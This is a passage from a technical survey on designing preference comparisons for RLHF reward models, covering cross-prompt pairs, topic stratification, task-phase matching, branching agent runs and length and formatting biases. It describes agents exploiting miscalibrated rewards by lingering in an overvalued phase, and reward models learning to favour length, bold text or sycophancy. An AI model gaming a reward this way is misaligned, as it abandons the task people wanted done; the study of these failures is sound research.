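In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) then studied what happens when a program selects the pairs to label. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each. Pairing answers only within a prompt gives 45 possible pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in total. Allowing pairs across prompts raises the total to about 12.5 million, from which the program sampled 20,000 candidates. It chose between 125 and 1,000 of these for labelling, then retrained the reward model.

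Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. The most reliable was D-optimal design, which chooses the set of pairs with the largest determinant of the information matrix. They applied it to the features in the last layer of the reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the features. The determinant is a number that grows as the comparisons determine all the weights more precisely. With two features whose differences are uncorrelated, it is the product of the matrix's two diagonal entries, so a set that gives no information about one feature has a determinant of zero. The rule favours pairs that differ in many ways but whose outcome is still uncertain.

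Comparing answers to different prompts made labelling more efficient in most cases. The gain was largest for a simpler rule, entropy sampling, which picks the pairs where each answer's predicted chance of being preferred is closest to 50%. This is probably because two answers to the same prompt are often near-copies when their scores are nearly equal, and the reward model learns little from comparing them. Answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many features.

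### Who supplied the labels

Both sets of experiments used simulated labels instead of human ones. An existing reward model, which the researchers call "golden", scored every answer, and a program turned the score gaps into choices with random errors. Sun and colleagues tried error rates between 5% and 38%, a range they consider realistic for people.

The simulated errors depended only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so answers to different questions were exactly as easy to compare as answers to the same question with the same gap. The simulation assumes this is also true for people, which is the main point in dispute.

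The golden scores may also not be comparable across prompts. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the golden models did too, no human judgements determined how their scores should differ between prompts. Part of the larger score gap between answers to different prompts would then be arbitrary, but the simulated annotators treated it as a difference in quality.

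Shen and colleagues argue that people could compare answers to different prompts if each combination of prompt and answer has a single value and people's comparisons follow it. They point out that changing one word in a prompt without changing its meaning should leave the answers comparable. But they also acknowledge that the reward may change so abruptly between prompts that what is learned from one doesn't apply to another.

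### What a policy can use

The trained policy depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When people compare answers to different prompts, their labels also reflect the gap between the prompts' average rewards.

In the earlier example, with σ = τ = β = 1, cross-prompt labels correctly identify the answer with the higher total score 77.8% of the time. But training the policy depends on which answer is better relative to its own prompt's average, and the labels get that right only about 68% of the time. For same-prompt pairs, both answers have the same prompt average, so the two comparisons are equivalent, and the labels are correct 72.5% of the time.

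More accurate labels can also be less informative. In the example, the factor p(1 − p) in the information matrix averages 0.18 for same-prompt pairs and 0.15 for cross-prompt pairs. For a feature that varies no more between prompts than within them, each cross-prompt pair therefore gives about a sixth less information. Shen and colleagues make a similar point with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. Crossing prompts can still help if it increases the differences between the answers' features enough to outweigh this loss.

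Both studies tested their reward models in simulation on answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison a policy needs, and the models trained on cross-prompt data still did better. This result is the best reply to the objection. If correct facts add the same amount to a score whatever the question, a reward model can learn their value from any pair of answers.

Comparing answers to different questions can mislead the reward model when a feature of the answers is correlated with something about the prompt. Suppose easy questions get 100-word answers with an average score of 3, and hard questions get 300-word answers with an average score of 1, but for any one question, another 100 words of explanation would add half a point. When annotators compare a typical easy answer with a typical hard one, the longer answer loses 88% of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for difficulty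 will learn that every extra 100 words lowers the score by a full point, and the policy will cut explanations that people wanted. Accounting for difficulty can avoid this mistake, but the reward model first has to learn about difficulty from the labels. With same-prompt pairs, it doesn't have to, as long as difficulty affects both answers equally.

### Evidence from people

The most direct human evidence comes from Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, who collected 2,000 comparisons from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some pairs shared an instruction. Others combined two different instructions at random, and the aim was to find which response better answered its own instruction. Workers could also call the two equal. Two people judged each pair, which shows how often they agreed:

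| Task | Agreement, same instruction | Agreement, different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Helpful answers in dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people can make both kinds of comparison with acceptable agreement. That is a fair reading, although their text gives the average agreement for different instructions as 68%, and these figures average 65.4%. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four conditions, the drop for summaries is a little over two standard errors, and the drop for dialogue could be due to chance.

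If errors depended only on the score gap, larger gaps across prompts should make annotators agree more often, with agreement rising from 64% to 70% in the example with σ = τ = β = 1. In the experiment, agreement instead fell for one task and hardly moved for the other. Either the gaps did not grow much, or judging across instructions added enough confusion to cancel the benefit. Such confusion is plausible for summaries, since the annotator has to keep two source posts in mind.

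Bansal and colleagues also trained language models on both kinds of comparison. Models trained with the different-instruction method beat models trained with ordinary DPO by 5.2 percentage points in win rate on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. This is encouraging for cross-prompt data, but ChatGPT supplied about 50,000 of the project's comparisons, far more than people did. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how well human labels of this kind would work.

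A much larger set of human votes is relevant to the assumption about errors. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, to see whether one score per model could account for how often each model beat each of the others. The scores could not account for the results between closely related models. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

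To measure this, the researchers multiplied the score gap by a factor k that depended on how the two models were related, with k = 1 for unrelated models. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. People separated related models more sharply than the score gap alone would suggest. One explanation, from Thurstone's model, is that errors shared by two similar outputs cancel in the comparison. Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes for versions and sizes compared with 35% for unrelated models, so comparisons of near-copies ended in either a tie or a fairly clear preference.

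If similarity sharpens judgement in this way, answers to different prompts should be harder to compare than answers to one prompt with the same score gap. When σ = τ, the typical gap is √2, or about 1.41, times as large across prompts as within one. The larger gap gives no advantage if people are 1.41 times as decisive per point of score when the prompt is the same, because the share of correct labels is then equal. The estimate of 1.37 for versions of one model shows that an effect of about this size can occur in human votes.

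The comparison is only suggestive, because Bakshi and colleagues studied models' average performance over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a single answer to a given prompt. They present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. Arena voters also don't compare answers to different prompts. A team considering cross-prompt labels could test this by having several people judge a few hundred same-prompt pairs and a few hundred cross-prompt pairs, then comparing how often they agreed and how long they took on each kind.

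Until someone runs that test on a larger scale, same-prompt pairs are the safer default for training a policy. The simulations suggest that the main weakness of these pairs can be reduced by choosing answers that differ more. Comparing answers to different prompts is most useful when a project has only one answer per prompt, as can happen with languages that few people write. It is also needed when scores must mean the same thing across prompts, for example if a system sends every answer below a fixed score to a human for review. Video-quality researchers also need a common scale. They usually compare versions of the same video, but Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019), in *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, examined how comparing different videos could help build such a scale.

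### Giving each topic enough pairs

Two answers to the same prompt normally share a topic, so comparing them holds topic fixed within each pair. The designer still has to decide how many pairs each topic gets. If no one sets these numbers, they will follow the mix of available prompts, and rare topics may get too few pairs to show what people want there.

Stratification solves this by dividing the prompts into topics first and then drawing a set number from each. The number depends on the smallest effect the designer wants to detect within a topic. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time. To distinguish this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a designer needs

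n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784

pairs that differ in length. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a topic that makes up 2% of prompts would get only 200 without stratification. The standard error of its preference rate would be 3.5 percentage points, too large to detect the effect reliably.

A reasonable plan is to give every important topic a minimum number of pairs and divide the rest in proportion to expected use. Averages over the whole dataset then need weights to reflect expected use. If a topic makes up 2% of use but 8% of the pairs, each of its pairs should count a quarter as much as it would in a proportional sample.

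Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used this kind of sampling in an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. He drew 1,200 of 8,830 responses, stratified by severity, model generation and the safety instructions given to the model, with at least 15 responses in each combination. The weighted sample had an average sycophancy score of 1.592, almost the same as the true average of 1.597.

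The source of the prompts can be confounded with topic. HelpSteer3-Preference took its prompts for code and for languages other than English from one collection of user conversations, and its prompts for general questions and for science and technology from another. If people appear to want different things from answers about code and answers to general questions, part of the difference may come from who wrote the prompts. Drawing the prompts for each topic from several sources makes it possible to separate the effect of topic from the effect of source.

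### Effects that differ between topics

Having enough pairs in each topic lets the designer check whether a nuisance variable works the same way in all of them. Keough's audit shows why this is worthwhile. In the 1,200 responses, longer answers had somewhat higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The correlations within single categories of prompt were very different:

| Prompts | Correlation of length with sycophancy |
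|---|---|
| All seven categories together | 0.18 |
| A user claims expertise to push a false statement | 0.55 |
| A user asks for help with a morally doubtful act | 0.51 |
| A user demands praise | −0.16 |

A single length correction estimated from all the responses would be too weak in the second and third rows and in the wrong direction in the last. The most sycophantic answers to demands for praise were short and effusive, so penalising length there would favour them.

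Keough offers two explanations for the positive correlations. The judges may have been biased towards finding sycophancy in longer answers, or longer answers may really have contained more flattery. He takes the negative correlation as evidence against a bias that works the same way everywhere. But language models supplied the scores, and the correlations were calculated across single responses to many different prompts, so they don't show which of two answers to the same prompt human annotators would choose. The negative correlation is also fairly small for a sample of this size, particularly since the same prompts recur across models. The large differences between categories are more secure.

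For preference data, the corresponding step is to let the weight on length vary by topic. If l is the difference in length within a pair and t is the topic, the score gap becomes

θ·x + γₜ l,

where x now holds the differences in the other features and γₜ is the length weight for that topic. Topics with few pairs will give noisy estimates, so analysts usually pull each γₜ towards the average over all topics, more strongly where data are scarce. This works only if length varies within pairs in every topic.

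The designer must also choose how finely to divide topics. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and allowed each model's score to differ between them. Their estimates of k stayed above 1, so differences between these topics did not explain why people separated related models so sharply. But the researchers caution that coarse topics can't remove all the differences between prompts. "Code", for example, includes both a beginner's request for an explanation and an expert's request for a terse fix, and the two users may want answers of very different lengths. Finer topics reduce this mixing, but each needs several hundred pairs of its own.

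Topic-level results can also help predict where the trained policy will do badly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how much performance fell when the policy was optimised for one of the others instead. When the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, a reward model's accuracy in four of the five categories correlated most strongly with the loss in that same category. Accuracy in mathematics, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss in mathematics and at most 0.56 with the loss in any other category.

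The pattern largely disappeared when Wen and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15. They suggest that training on one type of prompt may change how the policy answers others. Good accuracy within a topic therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on that topic after training, so designers also need to test the trained policy by topic.

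## Task phase: comparing behaviour from the same point in a task

A robot arm that opens a door has to reach the handle, grip it and then pull. These steps are the phases of the task. An agent's actions determine which phase it reaches and how long it stays there, so comparing only behaviour from the same phase can hide something the policy needs to learn.

Annotators usually judge such agents from segments, short stretches of behaviour shown as a clip or log. Two segments match strictly if they start from exactly the same situation, and loosely if they only come from similar parts of the task.

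### Starting from the same state

Early work matched starting points strictly. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked a simulated expert which of two short runs from the same state was closer to the target behaviour. Most runs lasted ten steps, but those on a simulated bicycle lasted 300, or a few seconds of riding. The expert program compared each run with what a hand-designed policy would have done from the same state, and its answers included random errors.

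This approach needs a simulator that can start from any state, and a way to pick states worth starting from. Wilson and colleagues suggested leaving out unimportant states, such as those where the bicycle has already crashed. Christiano and colleagues did not use common starting states, because their tasks had so many dimensions that an agent could never reach most randomly chosen states, and good behaviour occupied only a small part of the state space.

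### How the starting point affects a judgement

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the segment that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model and propose an alternative based on regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V*(s) for the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s until the task ends. If every action has a certain result, then

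regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

The first term is the return the agent could have obtained. The bracket adds the reward it collected to the return it can still obtain. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so that V* is minus the number of steps remaining. Two segments each start six steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the agent moves towards the goal, and its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. In the other, it moves away, and its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Both segments earn −2 points, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

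When two segments start in the same state, V*(start) is the same for both and cancels. If both also end in terminal states, where the task is over and no more reward is available, V*(end) is zero for both. Only the sums of rewards remain, so the two models agree. They may disagree when results depend on chance, because a winning lottery ticket brings a high return even if buying it was a bad decision.

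Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the rules of a delivery game on a grid and asking them to compare three-step segments. They excluded anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred crashing into a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.57 under the regret model and 0.62 under partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

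Neither model was quite right. When the researchers fitted the weights to the data, the value of the end state counted about as much as the reward along the way, but the value of the start state counted only about half as much as regret requires. People gave an agent some credit for starting in a good position. Suppose two segments both show perfect play and contain the same reward, but one starts ten points closer to the goal. With the fitted weights, the score gap is (0.32 − 0.18) × 10 = 1.4, so people should choose the closer one about 80% of the time.

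Starting both behaviours from the same point removes this effect, however much weight people give to the starting point. This is a stronger reason for matching than convenience, because no one has to know that weight or build it into the reward model.

### People prefer later segments

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, found a similar pattern in robot tasks. They took one-second segments from well-trained policies at different points in a task and asked labellers which did better at achieving the goal. The labellers mostly chose the segment that started later. Since all the segments showed skilled behaviour, regret alone would not predict this preference, but the reduced weight on the start would. The evidence is limited because the labellers were the authors, they gave 20 labels per task, and the question may favour segments close to the goal.

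If the later segment usually wins, comparing segments from different phases mostly confirms that later is better. It says little about how to grip a handle. Luan and colleagues estimated the resulting waste in a simplified task with S phases and A possible actions in each. They assumed that labels contain no errors and that the reward model is a table with a separate entry for every action in every phase. Sorting the actions within each phase then takes at least

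S · log₂(A!)

comparisons. With 100 phases and five actions, the sizes they used in a simulation, this comes to 691. For pairs drawn from all phases, their worst-case formula is log₂((SA)!) − log₂(S!), which gives 3,243.

The second figure overstates the minimum, because the formula counts only rankings that keep each phase's actions together. A ranking that mixes the phases but orders the actions within each phase correctly leads to the same policy. If such rankings also count as correct, the minimum falls to 691 here too.

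The other result has a firmer basis. If people's preference between phases always decides comparisons across phases, those comparisons give no information about actions within a phase. With 100 phases and five actions in each, only 4 of the 499 possible partners for an action belong to its own phase. Getting 691 pairs from the same phase would therefore take about 86,000 random draws. In general, the number of extra labels grows with the square of the number of phases.

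Unlike the table in the calculation, real reward models share what they learn between phases, so they need far fewer comparisons. A network that learns in one phase that jerky movements are bad can apply this in another.

### Finding segments from the same phase

Few tasks come with marked phases, and people may divide the same task differently. The step number is an obvious substitute, but a clumsy early policy may take 80 steps to reach a handle that a later policy reaches in 20. STAIR instead measures how easily the current policy gets from one state to another. Write p(y | x) for the chance of finding the policy in state y after starting from x, with later visits counting less. The temporal distance from x to y is

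d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)].

If the policy is ten times less likely to be in y when it starts from x than when it starts from y, the distance is log 10, or about 2.3. A neural network estimates the distances by learning to tell whether two states come from the same run. It keeps training on new runs as the policy improves.

A segment has a start and an end, so STAIR averages four distances between segments A and B:

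D = ¼ [d(start A, start B) + d(end A, end B) + d(start A, end B) + d(end A, start B)].

The first two terms are small when the segments start in similar places and end in similar places. The last two are small when little changes within either segment, which favours segments that stay within one phase.

Luan and colleagues combine this distance with a measure of uncertainty. Three reward models, trained from different starting parameters, predict which segment will win, and U is the variance of their predictions. After rescaling D and U to lie between 0 and 1, the program labels the pairs with the highest values of

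(2 − D) × (0.1 + U).

This favours matched pairs but does not require them. A completely mismatched pair with U = 0.6 scores 0.7, so it would go to the annotator before a perfectly matched pair with U = 0.2, which scores 0.6.

### How well it worked

Luan and colleagues mainly compared their method with an earlier one, PEBBLE, for which they selected pairs only by disagreement between reward models. The table gives the share of attempts in which the trained robot arm opened a door, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

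| Number of labels | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% ± 23 | 20% ± 18 |
| 2,000 | 78% ± 12 | 29% ± 17 |
| 5,000 | 100% ± 0 | 86% ± 13 |
| 10,000 | 100% ± 0 | 93% ± 7 |

The difference is about five standard errors at 2,000 labels. It is about two and a half at 500 and 5,000 labels, so those differences are less certain with only five runs of each method. STAIR also outperformed the other methods on the remaining multi-phase tasks and was competitive on walking and running tasks that have no clear phases.

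A scripted teacher, rather than a person, labelled these comparisons by choosing the segment with the larger total true task reward. STAIR's advantage therefore came from more informative pairs, not from pairs that people find easier to judge. Luan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it harder to compare actions from different parts of an activity, but they didn't measure whether matching made labelling faster or more consistent. In a separate check, they looked at shuffled pairs without knowing which method had chosen them, and judged that STAIR's pairs came from the same phase more often than PEBBLE's.

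Errors in the labels reduced performance on harder tasks. When the scripted teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, STAIR still opened the door almost every time, but its success rate at sweeping a block into a hole fell to 49%, from about 91% with perfect labels. PEBBLE's success rate was 30% with the same error rate.

### What same-phase pairs cannot determine

If annotators compare only segments of equal length from the same phase, adding a constant c to the reward for every step in that phase does not change the difference between the segments' total rewards. With 20-step segments, for example, both totals rise by 20c. Each phase's reward per step therefore has an unknown constant, which more labels of this kind will not determine.

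A policy can exploit such a constant if it can choose how long to stay in a phase. Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 too much per step while the arm is near the handle but has not gripped it. An agent that stays there for 60 extra steps gains 6 units of false return. If opening the door is worth only 5 units, the agent scores higher by staying there than by opening the door.

In the simplified task behind STAIR's theory, every action moves the agent to the next phase, so every policy spends exactly one step in each. The theory therefore favours matching more than many real tasks would. The robots in the experiments could linger in a phase, but mostly learned to finish. STAIR's selection rule allows some mismatched pairs, which may have supplied enough information about the constants. The network's shared parameters may also have helped.

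Knox and colleagues found the same problem at the scale of a whole task. Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. But in a task that can end early, the constant can change which behaviour is best. For example, if a task deducts one point per step, adding two points per step can change the best behaviour from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.

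This problem was serious in their first 1,437 human labels. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the partial-return model produced a policy that scored −12.7. The regret model, trained on the same labels, produced one that scored 0.999. The regret model can identify the constant because changing the per-step reward also changes V*, and therefore which actions count as mistakes.

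To help the partial-return model, the researchers collected two more kinds of pairs. One kind compared a segment that ended the task with one that did not. The other compared segments that ended at different times, such as one that reached a terminal state on its third step and one that did so on its first, followed by two empty steps. Adding the second kind solved the problem, and without it the score fell back to −12.7. If the empty steps have a reward of zero, adding a constant c to the reward for every other step changes one total by 3c and the other by c, so the labels give information about c.

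Setting the empty steps to zero assumes annotators put no value on time after the task. This may be wrong if a robot that finishes early can start on something else useful. Other common fixes also involve assumptions. Giving the rewards an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, picks a constant without evidence from people. Making every episode the same length removes the effect of a constant that all phases share, but an agent can still gain by spending more time in an overvalued phase.

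### Pairs that link the phases

A common start state doesn't cause this problem by itself. From the same start, an agent might spend 20 steps near the handle, or spend 10 there and 10 pulling the door. The two segments' totals include each phase's constant a different number of times, so a label on this pair gives information about whether the agent should move on. Requiring both segments to end in the same phase would remove that information. Progress is part of quality in most tasks, so matching on the end of a segment is a form of overmatching.

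A designer can use the information matrix to estimate how many linking pairs are needed. Let m be the number of extra steps that one segment spends in the first phase instead of the second. If the choice is close to even, each pair adds about 0.25 · m² to the information about the difference between the two constants. With m = 10, each pair adds 25, so 400 pairs give a standard error of 1/√(400 × 25) = 0.01 per step, or about 0.6 units of return over 60 steps of lingering. With m = 20, 100 pairs give the same standard error. These figures assume that other differences between the segments aren't correlated with m.

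The effect of linking pairs also depends on what annotators think they are judging. Suppose they prefer the segment that reaches the pulling phase because it ends closer to an open door. A partial-return reward model can represent this preference only by raising the reward for steps in that phase. The agent may then hurry to the door and hold it half open, collecting the extra reward at every step. Linking pairs should therefore cover every boundary between phases, including the end of the task.

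The designer can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this with pairs of segments that shared a start. When they displayed each segment's partial return or regret, people's choices followed that quantity more closely. This isn't possible in real projects, where the true reward is unknown. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked in the game they had trained on. In a new game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, probably because learning both regret and a new game was tiring. Changing only the question people were asked helped in some settings but not in others.

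In the experiment with a single game, training people to judge by partial return made their labels fit the partial-return model better, but the policies learned from those labels performed comparatively badly. Designers should therefore judge new instructions by the resulting policy as well as by how well the reward model predicts the labels.

Some agents, such as robots working outside a simulator, cannot return to an earlier state, so people cannot compare segments that start from the same point. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) designed a training method for this case that compares segments from arbitrary points. They assume that people judge a segment by its reward plus the value they expect after its last step, without correcting for where it started. Under this assumption, a segment that begins near the goal is preferred partly because of its head start. Their method uses the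 labels directly to make actions more or less likely in a given state, rather than training a reward model that could learn this advantage. The head start is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so it should mostly add noise rather than systematically bias the policy.

Because of the noise, the method needs several judgements of each pair to estimate how strongly people prefer one segment. It also assumes that people give no weight to the start, but Knox and colleagues found that they give it about half the weight that regret requires. A correction based only on the start should again average out, but it would still affect how many judgements are needed.

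### Why the results for prompts point the other way

STAIR did better by comparing behaviour within phases, whereas Sun and colleagues trained better reward models by comparing answers across prompts. We would expect the opposite from the comparisons a policy has to make, because an agent that can stay in a phase or leave it has to compare phases, but no policy has to compare prompts.

Much of the difference probably comes from the candidate pool. Crossing prompts helped mainly because one model's answers to the same prompt are often near-copies. Two attempts to grip a handle, perhaps from different points in training, can differ a lot even when they come from the same phase of the task. STAIR also looked for matched pairs on which its reward models disagreed, which helps avoid segments too similar to judge.

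A larger gap between groups also makes a pair less informative. If a later phase scores five points higher, the later segment wins 99.3% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) is then 0.007, compared with 0.25 for an even choice, so the pair gives about one thirty-eighth as much information about any given difference in features. In the earlier example, crossing prompts reduced this factor by only about a sixth.

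STAIR and Sun and colleagues both used labels generated by programs. STAIR's scripted teacher used one task reward for every phase, so its cross-phase labels were meaningful, if often predictable. Sun and colleagues' simulated labels may have lacked such a common scale. Both experiments may make crossed comparisons look better than they would with human annotators.

The two studies also tested success differently. Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so an error in a prompt's average score couldn't affect their test. STAIR's policies had to complete a whole task, and an error in one phase's constant could have kept the agent from finishing. Matched pairs can therefore be enough for prompts, but for phases, some pairs should link one phase to the next, even if most share a phase.

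### Language agents that branch from a shared history

For a language agent that searches the web or writes code, the history so far is mostly text. An engineer can easily copy it and let the agent continue from it twice, so both attempts share a starting point, as in the 2012 work. This is harder when the agent has also acted outside the text, for example by changing a database or sending an email. The engineer then needs to restore a saved copy of the environment, or a simulation of it, before the second attempt.

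Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, used such branches to train agents that answer questions by searching. They cut off a finished run near its end, let the agent redo the rest, and kept the new branch only if its outcome differed from the original's. The difference between a right and a wrong answer must then come from something after the cut. This matters because the outcome is often still undecided late in a run. When the researchers let agents continue 32 times from just before the final answer, the share of questions with at least one correct answer was 10% to 25% higher than with a single attempt.

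The method got an average of 42.2% of answers exactly right across four sets of questions, compared with 38.9% for the best competing method. This shows that branching helps an agent learn. It doesn't show whether people can judge the branches well, because the labels came from checking the answers rather than from human preferences.

Zhao and colleagues also observed lingering, where the agent keeps searching when it already has enough evidence. When a branch starts near the end of a run and the evidence looks incomplete, continuations that search further tend to be the ones that succeed, so training can teach the agent to linger. To counter this, they took correct runs that were longer than average and branched just before the second-to-last step. If a shorter continuation also reached the right answer, they stopped training from rewarding the extra step.

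*Think Less, Locally* (2026) compares continuations that start from the same piece of reasoning but stop at different points. The preferred continuation is the shortest one that passes a check, and the method keeps a pair only if the shorter version saves a minimum number of tokens (the word pieces a model processes). In effect, these are linking pairs for the boundary between working and finishing. They are safe to use only if the check covers everything that matters, since a person might value an extra step that explains the answer or catches a rare error.

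The choice of branching points determines which situations the labels cover. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) has the agent take over from an expert at each step of the expert's run, and pairs the agent's continuation with the expert's. These pairs show how to continue from a good position, but they show less about how to recover from the agent's own mistakes, because an expert rarely gets into those situations. Branching from the agent's own runs covers them, as long as the engineer repeats the branching when the policy changes.

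Many branching points produce no usable pair. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains agents to decide when to use an optional skill, and compares continuations with and without it. Branching at every place where the agent had used a skill left far fewer pairs per game than branching where the model was uncertain, because both continuations often reached the same outcome and such pairs were discarded. Human annotators could still label some of these pairs, since one route to the same result can be clearer, less risky or use fewer resources than the other.

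When no branches exist, a designer can match states from separate runs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) pairs intermediate states from a preferred and a rejected run by similarity of meaning, while keeping them in time order. Similarity of meaning serves the same purpose for text as temporal distance does for robots, but two states with similar wording may still have different chances of leading to success. The preference between two states also comes from the label on the whole run, so a good step in a rejected run can be labelled as the worse one.

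Human labels are rarer in this work. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) trains on outputs that people accepted or rejected in the same decision context, so the starting points match strictly. Single decisions are quick to judge, but their consequences may appear only later. If annotators read both branches to the end of the task, the values of the start and end states no longer affect the comparison, but there is much more to read. A reasonable compromise is to show short continuations for most pairs and complete ones for branches where the agent could stop, move on or keep working.

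## Length and style: matching them in the pair or adjusting for them afterwards

When the better of two answers is also the longer one, we can't tell from people's choices whether they rewarded quality or length. One way to find out is to make the weaker answer the longer one and ask the same people again. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers, and the better answers went from winning most comparisons to losing most.

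### Making the weaker answer longer

Yang and colleagues had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. They asked for three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by telling the model how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced to be. Lawyers then compared answers of different levels to the same task and chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

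A higher level nearly always meant more words. The excellent answer was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, and the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. For the follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of its weaker rival, with the same quality instructions but a target length of

T = 2E − B

words, where E is the length of the excellent answer and B that of the original rival. If these had 2,000 and 1,000 words, the new rival needed about 3,000. The excellent answer thus went from being 1,000 words longer to being 1,000 words shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of their earlier pairs in this new form.

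| Level of the weaker answer | Pairs | Excellent answer wins, original pair | Excellent answer wins, weaker answer lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To divide the original advantage into parts, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

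70.3 = 50 + Q + L
43.7 = 50 + Q − L.

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3, and their average minus 50 gives Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. At equal lengths, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. Converting the win rates to Bradley–Terry scores first gives almost the same split, with 0.56 points for length and 0.30 for the rest.

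The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 20.5 for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. With 300 independent judgements, each interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate, but these extend 6 to 7, probably because only twelve lawyers took part and they respond differently to length. Recruiting more lawyers would therefore narrow the intervals more than giving the same twelve more pairs.

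Yang and colleagues also warn that the calculation doesn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. The new 3,000-word answer may contain analysis that the 1,000-word version lacked, which would give the lawyers good reason to prefer it. If the model instead filled the space with repetition, the lawyers' taste for length is stronger than L indicates. The assumption of symmetry is also doubtful. The excellent answer starts out twice as long as its rival and ends up two thirds as long. If lawyers respond to proportions rather than word counts, the experiment did not fully reverse the effect of length, and L is again too low.

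### Lists, bold text and emojis

*A Long Way to Go* (Prasann Singhal and colleagues, 2023) examined how closely rewards follow length in RLHF and tried remedies such as balancing the training data by length. Researchers later became concerned about formatting too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted features of preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users and about 170,000 choices by GPT-4.

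| Feature | People: preferred vs rejected | GPT-4: preferred vs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 vs 160 | 325 vs 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% vs 4.5% | 42.8% vs 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% vs 31.7% | 61.7% vs 50.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.73% vs 0.62% | 1.99% vs 1.40% |

The preferences for length, bold text and lists appear in both columns, but they are stronger for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis. These counts compare different answers, so the preference for bold text may arise because better models use more of it. To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers removed each feature from 200 answers and had GPT-4 compare the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with lists 76%. They did not show people these pairs, so the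 study doesn't measure how much of the human preference is for the formatting itself.

A reward model can learn such a preference from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added pairs in which a bold answer beat the same answer without bold. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. We would expect this from the information matrix, because if no other pairs differ in bold text, the few that do determine the weight on bold text by themselves.

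Even when the researchers trained the reward model without any formatted pairs, it had a slight preference for bold, about two standard errors from an even split. When they used it to label answers for DPO training, the resulting policy still used more bold text and lists than the starting model.

### Adding length and formatting to the fit

Chatbot leaderboards adjust for length and formatting instead of matching on them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena extended its Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a strength βᵢ. With extra terms for style, the probability that people prefer the answer from chatbot i to the one from chatbot j is

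σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …),

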